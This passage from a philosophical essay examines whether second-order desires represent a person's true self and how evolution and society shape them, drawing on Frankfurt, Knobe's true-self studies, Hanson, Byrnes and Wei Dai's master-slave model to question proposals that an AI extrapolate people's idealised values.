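2. Her second-order desire expresses which side she has taken.
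3. Idealisation should serve the person, and not every force at work in her.
4. So idealisation should discount the drives she disowns.

The argument would explain why Yudkowsky weakens Fred's hatred of Steve but not his pity. Fred rejects the hatred, so an AI that acted on it would serve something in Fred rather than Fred himself. The argument requires only that Fred's second-order desire represent him, not that it be wise or kind.

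### Taking sides

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) compares some desires to muscle spasms. A spasm is a movement of someone's body that she does not make, and a wild impulse can similarly occur in her mind without being what she really wants. He imagines having a sudden desire to kill a son he loves. The desire revolts him, and he does all he can to stop it from affecting what he does. Frankfurt thinks that he would have the desire but would not really want to kill his son, and that he would have no reason to shoot him, not even a weak one that his love outweighs.

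According to Frankfurt, a desire only gives a person a problem, which is whether to identify with it or dissociate herself from it. He is answering philosophers who hold that any desire gives her at least a slight reason to satisfy it. If she identifies with the desire, she gives it some place among her priorities, however low. If she dissociates herself from it, she gives it none, and although it may still overpower her, it has no legitimate authority over her.

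Watson similarly thinks that the mother with the urge to drown her child sees nothing in favour of doing it. He adds that a rejected desire can give someone a different sort of reason, because leaving it unsatisfied may make her miserable. But this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and tranquillisers or a cold shower might do that just as well as satisfying it would.

These examples make it plausible that people can side against a desire. They are less helpful for understanding drives, because the father's murderous impulse is sudden and has nothing to do with the rest of his life. Martin's jealousy is harder to think of as a spasm, because it has lasted for years and affects what he notices about Elena and how he spends his evenings.

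People may also be in conflict without having taken a side. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) reports a discussion of Mark Pierpont, a devotee of the "ex-gay" movement, which encourages gay people to become straight. One writer, Noah Millman, would bet that Pierpont regards the man in conflict as the real Pierpont. Millman writes that the desires and the repression both come from Pierpont, rather than from the devil or society. If this is right, Pierpont can strongly want to lose his attraction to men without fully siding with that wish.

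### One more desire

Watson objected to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is just another desire. If a man wants to smoke, wants to abstain, and also wants not to want to smoke, we still need to know why the last of these desires should represent him. He might even be a wanton about it, with no preference about whether it prevails. Requiring a third-order desire in its favour would raise the same question about that desire, and so on without end.

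Second-order desires can also conflict with one another. Stump (1988), in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, gives an example based on Verkhovensky, a character in Dostoevsky's *The Possessed*. Verkhovensky might want to want to gamble because his friends would like him better, and want not to want to gamble because Mrs Stavrogin would admire him for it. Knowing that he has both second-order desires would not tell us which one speaks for him.

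Frankfurt saw the threat of a regress in 1971. In *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, Norris (2010) recounts his concession that perhaps only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop people from demanding endorsements at ever higher levels. Frankfurt thought a decisive commitment would end the series because it "resounds" through all the higher levels. Norris thinks this seems like a stopgap. If the commitment is open to criticism, the regress continues, and if it is not, Frankfurt has not explained what entitles it to overrule the person's other desires.

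In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared committing to a desire with checking a sum. A woman adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same total. She could keep checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary if she is confident that she would keep getting the same result. Similarly, a person can stop reflecting on a desire when she has no reservations about it and expects to find none.

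This shows that the woman can reasonably stop checking, but the sum has a correct total whether or not she is confident of it. If her commitment to a desire is like that confidence, it must be about an existing fact, such as which desire is really hers, and we still need an account of that fact. If the commitment itself makes the desire hers, she had nothing to check.

Frankfurt revised his account again in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), requiring the person to be satisfied with her second-order desire. By this he meant that she has no interest in changing how things are with her. This stops the regress because satisfaction is the absence of a wish to change, not another desire, so it doesn't need its own endorsement.

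However, a person can lack such a wish for many reasons. One smoker has no wish to change her mind about quitting because she has thought it through. Another is too depressed to want to change anything, and a third has never questioned what her parents told her about smoking. Frankfurt tried to deal with this by requiring that the satisfaction come from the person's appreciation of her own condition. But a depressed woman may understand her condition very well. In his later lectures, Frankfurt even allows that people can accept their desires in "weary resignation". If such acceptance is enough, a smoker who has given up hope of quitting may count as identified with her craving.

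Other philosophers have tried to strengthen the second-order attitude instead. Sayre-McCord and Smith discuss two attempts in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*. Watson required the attitude to reflect the person's judgement of what is worth doing. Michael Bratman proposed that a desire is a person's own when she has a policy of treating it as a source of reasons. Such policies last and help her organise her life over time, so they seem more representative of her than a passing wish.

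Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether someone could have the kind of policy Bratman describes, of acting on a desire, and still believe that the desire gives them no reason to act. A man might have a policy of acting on a grudge he inherited from his father and think the grudge worthless. If so, they doubt that the policy makes the desire his own in any important sense. If not, having the policy amounts to judging that the desire gives him a reason, which is close to Watson's view.

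Stump adds judgement to Frankfurt's theory. On her version, a person has a second-order volition only if their intellect presents being moved by a certain desire as good under some description. The person's reasoning may be hasty, unconscious or invalid, but there must be some. Because the person can give a reason for such a volition, it is more than another desire competing with the rest.

This is the most promising answer to Watson, but it shifts authority from the second-order desire to the person's judgement about what is good. Her wanting to want something matters because it follows from that judgement. Lewis could not accept this, because he defined value in terms of wanting to want. Yudkowsky could, but he would then have to correct the judgement when it was mistaken, rather than simply carry out the wish that came from it.

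Another question is whether people should aim to be wholehearted at all. *In Defense of Ambivalence*, by Feldman and Hazlett, argues that conflicting desires sometimes contribute to a person's well-being. For example, a woman who has emigrated may be glad she did but half want to go home. If she became wholehearted about her new country, she might phone her sister less often and stop understanding why her cousins stayed. An idealisation that settled all her conflicts could take away something good for her.

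### Larry and Huckleberry Finn

Even a second-order desire that a person has reasoned about and fully accepts may seem to represent her poorly. Larry, who is attracted to men and wishes he were not, grew up among people who taught him that homosexuality is disgusting and wrong. When he notices his attraction to his friend Ted, he is repelled and desperately wants the feeling to stop. According to the argument for authority, the wish represents Larry and the attraction is merely a force in him. Many people would say the reverse, that Larry is a gay man whose upbringing has left him with a wish that is not truly his own.

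Frankfurt cannot easily agree with them. He holds that people become responsible for their characters by identifying with some of their attitudes, whether or not they caused themselves to have those attitudes. For him, responsibility depends on a person's present effort to define himself, which Larry is making, and not on how he came to be as he is.

Nomy Arpaly discusses a similar case in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two men looking for runaways ask about the man on his raft, Huck tells them the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has been weak and done wrong.

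Arpaly thinks Huck is responding to what actually matters morally, not merely being soft-hearted, and that he deserves praise for it even though he could not describe it that way. While travelling with Jim, he has come to see him as a person like himself, and this makes him unable to give Jim up. In the novel, Huck mainly judges that he ought to act differently, and it is less clear that he wants to lose his feeling for Jim. If we suppose that he does, an idealisation that discounted the feeling because Huck disowned it would favour handing Jim over. Using his judgement of what he ought to do instead, as Watson might suggest, would lead to the same result.

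The natural reply is that these second-order desires rest on false beliefs. Huck has absorbed falsehoods about black people, and Larry may think that God will punish him. Yudkowsky's procedure starts with knowledge for this reason. If Larry learned that nobody will be punished, and that men who love men can be as happy as anyone else, he might stop wishing to change. Perhaps he only wanted to do the right thing and was mistaken about what that involved. His wish to change would then have been instrumental, like the sleepy person's wish to enjoy Mountain Dew.

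This is probably true of many people like Larry. But if a theory defines value by idealised desires, we cannot start by correcting Larry's beliefs about whether a relationship with Ted would be good, because that depends on what he would want once his desires were idealised. We can only correct his beliefs about other matters, such as what such relationships are like and what happens to the people in them.

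Suppose that Larry has no false beliefs left. He has stopped going to church, has several gay friends, thinks there is nothing wrong with how they live and knows where his disgust came from. He still wants, for its own sake, to be a man who desires women. This wish is consistent with everything he now believes. A reaction acquired early in life may persist whatever someone learns, as Martin's jealousy does, and so may a wish that grew up with it. If Larry's wish persisted in this way, it would pass Brandt's test. If he still felt the same after fully imagining a life with Ted, that life would not be a value for him on Lewis's definition. Yudkowsky's AI would ignore his attraction if he did not want it counted.

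A defender of these theories could accept the result. People may have unusual ideals, and if there were a safe pill that changed sexual orientation, this Larry might take it and be content. But without the pill, discounting Larry's attraction to men would not remove it, and anyone who acted on his idealised values would help him arrange his life as if he did not have it. He might spend forty years married to a woman he did not desire.

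The defender could also ask whether Larry wants to go on having his wish. If he would gladly lose it, he has a third-order desire that favours his attraction. That reply would help with some men in his position, but another might have no objection to the wish and so be satisfied with it in Frankfurt's sense. Finally, the defender could predict that nobody would keep such a wish after fully imagining both lives. The theory would then give an acceptable answer only because of a contingent fact about human psychology.

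Fred's hatred and Larry's attraction have the same place in the two men's psychology. Each is a lasting disposition that the man wants to lose, and would still want to lose if he knew the facts. Someone who thinks an idealisation should discount Fred's hatred but not Larry's attraction must be relying on some other difference, most obviously that hatred is bad and love is good.

### Where people locate the true self

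Experiments suggest that many people rely on this difference. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, begins with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she did not. Many people think the craving is not part of her true self, and philosophers have usually explained this by pointing out that she rejects it. In Knobe's reversed case, Sandra has a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it, because her friends all use the drug and she wants to fit in. She now rejects the aversion, but people tend to regard it as part of her true self. Knobe concludes that in both cases people attribute to Sandra's true self whatever draws her towards something good, regardless of what she rejects.

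Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this tendency in three studies. In the first, 130 people read short descriptions of someone whose behaviour had changed. Some changes were morally good, such as from neglecting one's children to looking after them. Others were the same changes in reverse, and others were neutral, such as a change in which kind of computer the person preferred. Participants said whether each change came from the person's "true self", "surface self" or neither. The true self was defined as the deepest and most essential part of the person, and the surface self as what the person had learned from society or other people. Participants chose the true self more often for good changes than for bad ones.

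The second study, with 201 people, compared liberals and conservatives. Four of its changes were in a conservative direction, including from atheism to religion and from homosexuality to heterosexuality. Four were in a liberal direction, including from sexism to treating men and women equally. Each group was more likely to see a true self emerging when it approved of the change. The third study was about mental conflict like Larry's. Liberals were more likely to see a man's attraction to men as part of his true self, while conservatives were more likely to see his belief that homosexuality is wrong as part of it.

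Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of four bad changes and 1.46 of four neutral ones. The difference between good and bad changes was large in some stories and absent in others. When a police officer changed for the better, 79% attributed the change to his true self, compared with 50% when he changed for the worse. When someone began to treat a romantic partner better or worse, the figures were 63% and 68%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

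The political effect was much stronger than in the original study. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 9, of how far a change came from the person's true self:

| Participants | Change in a liberal direction | Change in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The interaction between a participant's politics and the direction of the change accounted for about 4% of the relevant variation in ratings in the original and about 35% in the replication. The effect of the contrast between good, bad and neutral changes was smaller in the replication, at 20% instead of 39%. Lee and Feldman did not repeat the third study, which involved religion. They mention similar findings by other researchers across cultures and age groups.

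Participants still attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self, so people do not deny that bad traits can be deep. These stories also describe changes in behaviour without mentioning second-order desires, so they cannot show directly how much weight people give to such desires. Knobe's comparison of the two Sandras is more relevant. He also describes a Sandra who is strongly drawn to one university subject but concludes whenever she thinks about it that she should study another. She wants to stop wanting the first, though neither subject is better than the other. According to Knobe, most people see her unreflective desire, rather than the one she endorses, as part of her true self.

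These findings weaken an important source of support for the argument. Frankfurt's unwilling addict makes it seem obvious that a second-order desire speaks for the person, but if that impression comes from the badness of addiction, the example is not evidence about second-order desires. Knobe suggests that the badness of an urge is easy to confuse with the person's rejection of it, because the urges people reject on reflection are so often bad. The findings don't show what a person's true self is, or whether she has one, since people could be wrong to locate it on the side they approve of.

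The same bias could affect anyone who judges a theory of idealisation by its results. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, argue that beliefs about the true self also influence what we think another person values. We may agree too readily that Fred's volition excludes murder because we would not want it to include murder. We could correct for this by imagining a Fred who pities Steve and wishes he were hard enough to kill him. If this Fred's second-order desire has authority, the AI should discount his pity.

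### Disowned drives that still count

Larry's wish may show where he stands, but it wouldn't follow that we serve him by ignoring what he disowns. That depends partly on whether serving him means promoting his well-being or his ideals.

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) defends the view that a person's life goes better as she gets more of what she wants. He counts actual desires rather than idealised ones, whether or not their owner endorses them. His one restriction is that she must be genuinely attracted to the thing, not merely disposed to pursue it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees but finds nothing appealing about it. Heathwood thinks that turning on a radio does this man no good.

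Heathwood applies the distinction to an addict in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Every morning the addict wakes with a very strong desire for an injection, and the desire would become painful if he had to wait more than an hour. He always has a supply, and neither the injection nor its effects are pleasant or unpleasant. Parfit thought it implausible that giving someone this addiction would benefit them. Heathwood agrees, provided the addict feels only a compulsion. But if the drug really appeals to him every morning and does no harm, Heathwood thinks the addiction is good for him even if he wishes he didn't have it. It is more like a new hobby than an ordinary addiction, since it doesn't interfere with his work, health or relationships.

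Heathwood's view explains why giving up a disowned drive can be a loss. In another of his examples, a smoker spends a month resisting cigarettes and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. He kept his resolution, but he had a miserable month and gained nothing from it. Similarly, if Larry avoids Ted for the rest of his life, he misses something that strongly attracts him, which counts against his well-being however firmly he disowns the attraction.

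If the idea of being a different sort of man genuinely appeals to Larry, satisfying that desire would benefit him too. Heathwood notes that guilt involves a genuine aversion to what one has done, so a relationship with Ted would frustrate some of Larry's desires while satisfying others. Larry's wish to be different therefore affects how much he would benefit overall, but his attraction to Ted still counts. A critic might object that on this view Fred would benefit from Steve's ruin. Heathwood can accept this, since a benefit to Fred need not justify the harm to Steve.

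Sayre-McCord and Smith question the contrast between a person and the forces in her. An alcoholic may sincerely want not to be moved by her desire for drink, but that desire may still be a central part of who she is. She would be disingenuous if she said it was not really hers. They think that Frankfurt may have described what it is to own a desire willingly, but that people can also recognise themselves in desires they would rather not have.

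One proposal is that an attitude is a person's own if it is robust, meaning it would remain stable through new experience, information and reflection. For example, a mother may be equally sure that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian Rules football. A few bad results would change her mind about the Swans, but almost nothing would change her mind about her son, so the belief about him is more characteristic of her. This holds even if she believes it only because she wants it to be true.

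By this standard, evolved drives would be among the desires that are most a person's own. Martin's jealousy has persisted despite everything he knows about Elena, and a description of him that left it out would be misleading. But a robust desire need not be good, or one that anybody should act on. Sayre-McCord and Smith want to separate the question of which desires are a person's own from that of which ones should be. The alcoholic's friends can admit that the desire to drink is hers, and that she will miss drinking, and still help her to stop. They can act on her request for help, her wish to keep her job and what they know about her liver without supposing that the desire to drink is someone else's.

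## Evolution and society shape second-order desires too

When someone hates his own jealousy and wants to lose it, that wish has a history, just as the jealousy does. He can form such a wish because of the brain he inherited, and he formed this one partly because of how his parents raised him and what his friends admire. According to the symmetry objection, if he counts it against his jealousy that it is a leftover from the Stone Age, he should also count the origin of his wish against the wish.

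The objection applies to anyone who discounts drives because evolution produced them but treats wishes about those drives as the person's own, and not to someone who accepts that a drive's origin is in itself no reason to keep or discard it. How serious the objection is depends on where the wishes come from.

### Where the wish to be better comes from

A person who is tired, thirsty, hungry and in danger cannot deal with all four problems at once. She does better if she can judge what to do first, and if that judgement changes what she is motivated to do. Suikkanen (2023), in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, also gives the example of a group hunt. Some members must find the animals, others must chase them, and others must release the traps. Everyone may want the last job because it is the easiest. The hunters will catch more food if they can agree on who ought to do what,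 and each then wants to do their part.

Suikkanen therefore assumes that the ability to make such judgements is an adaptation, though he doesn't try to prove it. On one theory he describes, to judge that I should tell the truth is to desire to desire to tell the truth. If that theory is right, people evolved the ability to have second-order desires because it helped them plan and cooperate. On other theories, the judgement is a belief that produces a desire, and Suikkanen thinks the evolutionary argument cannot show which of these theories is right.

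This would explain why people can have wishes about their desires, but not why they have the particular wishes they do. The economist Robin Hanson has a less flattering explanation of those. In *The End of Hypocrisy?* (2003), he wrote that most people seem to have evolved to profess high ideals but to follow them mainly under social pressure. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, he compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, which finds a high-minded story for whatever the company does. The department can sometimes stop the company from doing something that would look very bad, but profit has more influence on the company's actions.

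Hanson connects this with the difference between "near" thinking, which deals with concrete matters close at hand, and "far" thinking, which deals with distant or abstract ones. According to *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs*, far thinking is better at presenting our identity and values to others, and we don't notice this role because noticing it would defeat the purpose. *Beware Commitment* adds that our foraging ancestors had little ability to hold one another to promises, so they could profess ideals without giving up much for them.

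As evidence, Hanson quotes a study of policies and personal plans, such as exercising, that people thought they should support but did not much want to. People supported these more when they would start in the distant future, such as in two years, than when they would start as soon as possible. This fits his account, but people also tend to worry less about distant downsides, which could produce the same result without any concern for reputation.

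He also observes that people rarely sign contracts that would force them to live up to their ideals, such as one that fines them if they fail to lose weight. He infers that we talk as if we want our far thinking to be in control but act to keep our near thinking in control. Some people may refuse such a contract for other reasons, such as fear of having to pay the fine even if they fell ill.

If Hanson is right, the wish to be a better person is a typical product of far thinking. He is therefore wary of the part of Yudkowsky's proposal that refers to the people we wished we were. A process that corrected only mistakes would be hard to object to, but Hanson expects its designers would have to fill in many details, and he fears they would favour far ideals in doing so.

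Even if evolution and culture shaped people's ideals, those ideals could still be sincere. In *Hidden Motives*, an episode of the podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*, Hanson explains that his work on hidden motives concerns "distal" ones, the genetic and cultural evolution that shaped a behaviour. A woman may wish she were more generous because such wishes improved her ancestors' reputations, but still want generosity for its own sake, just as a mother loves her child for the child's sake.

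Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about what to do with this information. Hanson thinks someone who discovers his own hypocrisy can either start living up to his ideals or admit that he cares about them less than he thought. He recommends accepting that one's motives are less ideal than one wishes. Yudkowsky replied in a comment on *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* that his own actions may well have causes he is unaware of, but his ideals are still the ones he chose, and he now has to enforce that decision. Hanson's evidence about behaviour does not settle the disagreement, because a person can fail to live up to an ideal he really holds, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does.

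In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes (2025) proposes that an innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward, connects second-order desires with admiration in people alive today. This is the drive he suggested in the debate about status, which makes other people's good feelings about us rewarding. He thinks it also works when we are alone and only imagine what a friend would think.

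Byrnes describes an agent that lacks the drive. For this agent, wanting something mainly helps it get that thing. If it wants sweets, it therefore has a reason to want to want them, and its second-order desires copy its first-order ones. But people often want sweets and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they liked it. Byrnes believes that such wishes come mostly from Approval Reward, and that the desires we endorse are roughly the ones that would impress our friends and idols if they could read our minds.

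Suppose a student enjoys both poker and the piano but doesn't have time for both. She may wish she cared less about poker if her friends are musicians, or less about the piano if they are gamblers, even though her two first-order desires could be equally strong in each case. Byrnes also thinks this explains why people don't mind their values changing as they grow older. An agent without Approval Reward that wanted to cure cancer would want to keep that desire until it succeeded, whereas a person whose friends admire open-mindedness may be glad to change.

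Byrnes recalls a funder of AI safety work telling him that urges come from human nature and desires come from "reason". Byrnes agrees that the two tend to have different sources, but he thinks desires tend to come from an innate social drive and urges from other innate drives, such as hunger. If so, a man who sides with his wish to be less jealous against his jealousy is siding with one part of human nature against another.

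Byrnes's proposed brain circuit is still hypothetical, and he allows that second-order desires have other sources. A smoker who wants to lose her craving because she fears cancer doesn't need to imagine anyone's approval. Byrnes also suggests that some sociopaths may lack Approval Reward. If Anthony is one of them, his wish to want to help people must have another source, perhaps a belief that wanting to help would make his own life go better.

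### Whose preferences to extrapolate

Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) describes a simple imaginary agent for testing proposals to extrapolate people's preferences. The agent has an unconscious part, the "master", and a conscious part, the "slave". The unconscious part wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act directly, but it controls the conscious part by rewarding it with pleasure, punishing it with pain, and rewriting which things it wants for their own sake.

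The conscious part decides what the agent does and says. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain and whatever else the unconscious part has made it want, but it is normally unaware of the unconscious part's influence. Suppose Nora's unconscious part sees a chance to win status in mathematics, so it makes her obsessed with number theory. Years later, politics offers more status and power, and Nora suddenly feels that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that she should go into politics and philanthropy.

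Wei Dai points out that this agent resembles people in several ways. Nora can honestly say that she loves mathematics for its own sake, because the part of her that speaks doesn't know about the status. She wants pleasure but would refuse a machine that gave it to her endlessly. Someone attached to the machine would have little chance of sex, status or power, so her unconscious part has made her averse to it. She may seek power for altruistic reasons and lose interest in altruism once she has it. The model also allows people's interests to vary widely, from abstract art to model trains.

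The model does not explicitly include second-order desires, but they are easy to add. Suppose Nora notices that she keeps checking how often other mathematicians cite her, and wishes she did not care. Mathematicians admire colleagues who care only about the mathematics, so her unconscious part might have given her this wish to make her more admirable. In that case, her interest in citations and her wish to lose it would both come from the pursuit of status.

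An AI that wanted to extrapolate Nora's preferences would have to decide whose preferences they are. Wei Dai considers three answers.

One option is to treat Nora as a single agent whose real aims are those of her unconscious part. Her love of number theory is then only a means to those aims, like the smaller goals that many processes in a mind pursue, which we don't usually count among a person's values. On this view, the AI should get Nora status by the quickest route, and her wish not to care about citations would count only if it helped her gain status.

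But the AI would be ignoring everything Nora knows she wants. Wei Dai suggests that perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, and her unconscious part presumably isn't conscious. Her conscious part can also act against the unconscious one. Nora could build an altruistic AI and switch it on before her unconscious part had time to remove her altruism.

A second answer is to extrapolate only the conscious part. The AI would then promote number theory and help Nora stop caring about citations. But if it had examined her a few years later, it would have promoted a political career. Wei Dai thinks it seems wrong for the result to depend so much on when the AI happens to examine her.

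A commenter asks what is wrong with a desire having a random origin. People often fall in love because of a chance meeting, and they love each other no less when they reflect on this. The comparison is a good answer to someone who thinks a desire must have a dignified origin, but it is less helpful on the question of when preferences should be fixed. A man who is glad that he happened to meet his wife might still object if a machine had permanently fixed his preferences the year before he met her.

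The third answer is a compromise between the two parts. Wei Dai thinks this is closest to Hanson's view but doesn't understand the reasons for it. In *Beware Commitment*, Hanson describes the mind as a delicate balance between near and far tendencies and warns against helping one side win too decisively. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't specify how much weight each side should have.

A compromise also has a problem when one side can rewrite the other. Suppose each part rates two careers out of 10, and the AI takes the average:

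| | Number theory | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious part | 5 | 8 |
| Conscious part before rewriting | 9 | 2 |
| Conscious part after rewriting | 2 | 9 |

Number theory wins by 7 to 5 before the rewriting, but politics wins by 8.5 to 3.5 afterwards. The unconscious part is in effect counted twice, once directly and once through the conscious part. To prevent this, the AI would have to decide which of Nora's conscious desires are independent enough to count. But in this model, the unconscious part gave her all of them except the desires for pleasure and freedom from pain.

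Another commenter would let the conscious part decide, and give weight to the unconscious part's aims only as far as the conscious part cares about them. Someone else asks what the conscious part would say if it learned about the unconscious part. Wei Dai replies that he doesn't know and that this is one of his own questions. Nora might be horrified, or she might be amused and keep working on her theorems.

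### Whether the unconscious part has aims

Several readers doubted that real people are built like Nora. One argued that the unconscious part can't control pain as much as it does in the model, because torture would not hurt if that part could switch off pain whenever it did not serve its aims. The same reader thought that too few people gain status from mathematics for status to explain why so many work hard at it. The reader suggested that their obsession may instead be a side effect of a general tendency to concentrate on whatever one's society encourages, which once helped people learn skills such as hunting whales.

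Alexander (2010) developed the model further in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* and defended it in the comments. He argued that people must display good motives to succeed, and that they would convince nobody if they never acted on them. Selection could therefore favour people whose conscious ideals were sincere and had some influence over their behaviour.

One commenter said that she had a single mind and was aware of only some of its activity. Another didn't object to distinguishing conscious from unconscious processes, but thought it a mistake to credit the unconscious ones with coherent goals and sophisticated plans. If they have no such goals, there are no hidden real aims for the AI to find. Wei Dai's first answer then fails for another reason, and the compromise loses one of its parties.

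Kaj Sotala, who also writes on LessWrong, raises a similar doubt using a different two-layer model. He borrows a comparison with a computer game. The "character" is everything a person consciously experiences, including her preferences. The "player" is the brain's learning machinery, which keeps changing the character in response to rewards. Sotala objects that Armstrong's synthesis is based only on the character. A person may wish to be more generous, for example, because the player has learned that people admire generosity.

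In his example, a man believes he wants as much cheesecake as possible. He generally feels unsafe, and part of his brain has come to associate cheesecake with safety. An AI takes his conscious preference at face value and fills the world with cheesecake, but he feels no safer, and his theories about why cheesecake matters so much begin to seem unconvincing.

The man's desire resembles Fred's desire for box A, because cheesecake will not give him what he hoped for. Information about the lower layer can therefore correct the upper one. A wish to lose a drive could contain the same sort of mistake. If Nora wants to stop caring about citations because she expects to feel at peace, but she would feel just as restless, she has a reason to reconsider.

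But Sotala does not conclude that the AI should follow the player instead. He doubts that the player has anything we should call values, because it responds to rewards and has no concept of death, fairness or the future. He suspects that human values belong partly to each layer, but says he is confused about how to combine them.

### Neurath's boat

Social influence can also work without a drive for approval, when people pick up ideas from others and come to judge themselves by them. In the passage reprinted in *Stanovich on CEV*, Stanovich warns that a person's higher-order judgements may contain harmful memes. Memes are ideas that people copy from one another, and like genes, they can spread widely without benefiting the people who carry them. Frankfurt's account of higher-order desires does not rule this out. A girl who learns from magazines that hunger is a weakness may wish to lose her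 appetite, and asking whether she endorses that wish will not help if she has also learned to be proud of it.

Stanovich thinks that no level of a person's desires has a special status, and that she can use any of them to examine the rest. He says that philosophers have tended instead to treat her highest-level desire as her true self. He illustrates his own view with an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which sailors at sea discover that some planks of their boat are rotten. They can't bring the boat ashore to repair it, so they have to stand on some planks while they replace others.

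The girl might start from a first-order desire, such as wanting to run with her friends without feeling faint, and use it to question her wish to lose her appetite. Or she might start from a second-order desire, such as wanting to care less about photographs of models, and use it to question her first-order desire to be thin. Stanovich admits that the method may fail, because the desire she relies on may itself be flawed, just as a sailor may unknowingly stand on a rotten plank. If several of her desires came from the same magazines, they may support one another.

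Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, raises a similar problem for reflection as a whole. She argues that natural selection gave our ancestors basic evaluative tendencies, such as feeling that a threat to one's child calls for a response, and that these strongly influenced the judgements people now reach by thinking. She grants that we can notice such a tendency in ourselves and disavow it, but argues that we can only assess one evaluation by using others. If selection contaminated the evaluations we began with, "the tools of rational reflection were equally contaminated".

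She asks us to imagine that humans had evolved to be more like lions, so that a man often felt that the situation called for him to kill children who were not his own. Our considered judgements would presumably have been different too. The example extends to second-order desires. A man in that species who felt no urge to kill his stepchildren might be ashamed of himself and wish that he did.

Street argues against realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist can say that natural selection had nothing to do with these truths, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if many of our judgements were correct. Alternatively, the realist can say that selection favoured people who recognised the truths. Street thinks a better scientific explanation is that judgements such as "I should look after my children" led people to behave in ways that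 left more descendants. She adds that any good causal explanation of our values could raise the same problem, which would include an explanation based on upbringing.

If someone thinks jealousy is bad regardless of what anyone wants, Street's argument threatens their wish to lose it as much as the jealousy itself. Lewis avoids the dilemma by defining values in terms of our attitudes. Street says that on such views, it does not matter how we came to have the attitudes on which value depends. But this gives second-order desires no advantage over first-order ones, since both are attitudes.

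Some philosophers have tried to find an evaluation that evolution did not shape. Bramble's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain* (2017) discusses an argument by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer about the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Believing this principle would have hindered our ancestors by leading them to spend time and food on strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think people came to believe it by reasoning, an ability that evolved because it was useful for other things.

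If they are right, the symmetry may not hold in some cases. For example, a father might love his own children more than other people's and wish he cared about all children equally. Evolution would explain his partiality but not the principle behind his wish. However, Hanson and Byrnes explain the wish by people's admiration for those who express such concern. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, also denies that moral reflection is independent of evolution, arguing that it relies on an evolved grasp of moral properties that people have before they reflect.

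Guy Kahane objects that Lazari-Radek and Singer's standard would remove too much. Evolution seems to explain the belief that pain is bad for us easily, so the standard would remove that belief too. The father would then know that he should care about every child equally, but not that he should spare them pain. Kahane says that the ideas about well-being that might survive include ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths. Bramble defends Singer by replying that creatures may have hated pain from the beginning because it really is bad for them, and that selection then favoured those who happened to feel pain when injured. That might save the belief about pain, but a person would need a similar argument for everything else she cared about.

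### Replies to the symmetry objection

The simplest reply is that a desire's origin is no objection to it, whether the desire is first-order or second-order. This avoids the symmetry problem because it doesn't use origin to discount either kind. Yudkowsky takes this view of his ideals, and the commenter who compared random desires to love takes it of desires generally. On this view, Martin cannot dismiss his jealousy just because it helped his ancestors have children, and Hanson's readers cannot dismiss their wish to be generous just because it helped their ancestors win friends.

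The reply means that people who want to disown a drive can no longer say that the drive belongs to their genes while the wish to lose it belongs to them. Larry's friends also cannot reject his wish to change just because he got it from his upbringing. They would have to find something else wrong with it, such as a false belief behind it or the harm it does him.

People may still use the origin of a second-order desire as evidence. If an idea spread because it made people obey those who taught it, that is a reason to check whether it is true and good for the people who hold it. But the same applies to a first-order desire, such as a taste that an advertiser encouraged.

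Another reply is to count only the desires that would survive if the person knew where they came from. One could tell Nora about her unconscious part and count only what she still wanted afterwards. This treats first-order and second-order desires alike, and it would remove some second-order desires that deserve suspicion. The girl might stop wishing to lose her appetite when she learned that the magazines made money from diet advertisements.

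However, many evolved drives would pass this test easily. Martin already knows the evolutionary explanation of his jealousy and is as jealous as ever. Larry's wish might pass too. How someone reacts to learning where a desire came from also depends on her other attitudes, which have origins of their own. If Byrnes is right, a person who discovers that she wants something because she wants to be admired may reject that desire partly because the motive isn't admirable, so the test would favour desires with flattering origins.

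Muehlhauser and Helm suggest counting a desire only if the person approved of the process that produced it, which would make the test stricter. But if someone objected to natural selection because it is indifferent to her welfare, this test would exclude many of her wishes about her drives as well as the drives themselves.

The remaining reply is to accept the symmetry and give weight to both parts of the mind, or to both levels of desire, instead of looking for an untainted part of the person. Hanson's balance is one version. Stanovich's boat is another, though it assigns no fixed weights. A person examines her desires by relying on whichever of them seem soundest at the time.

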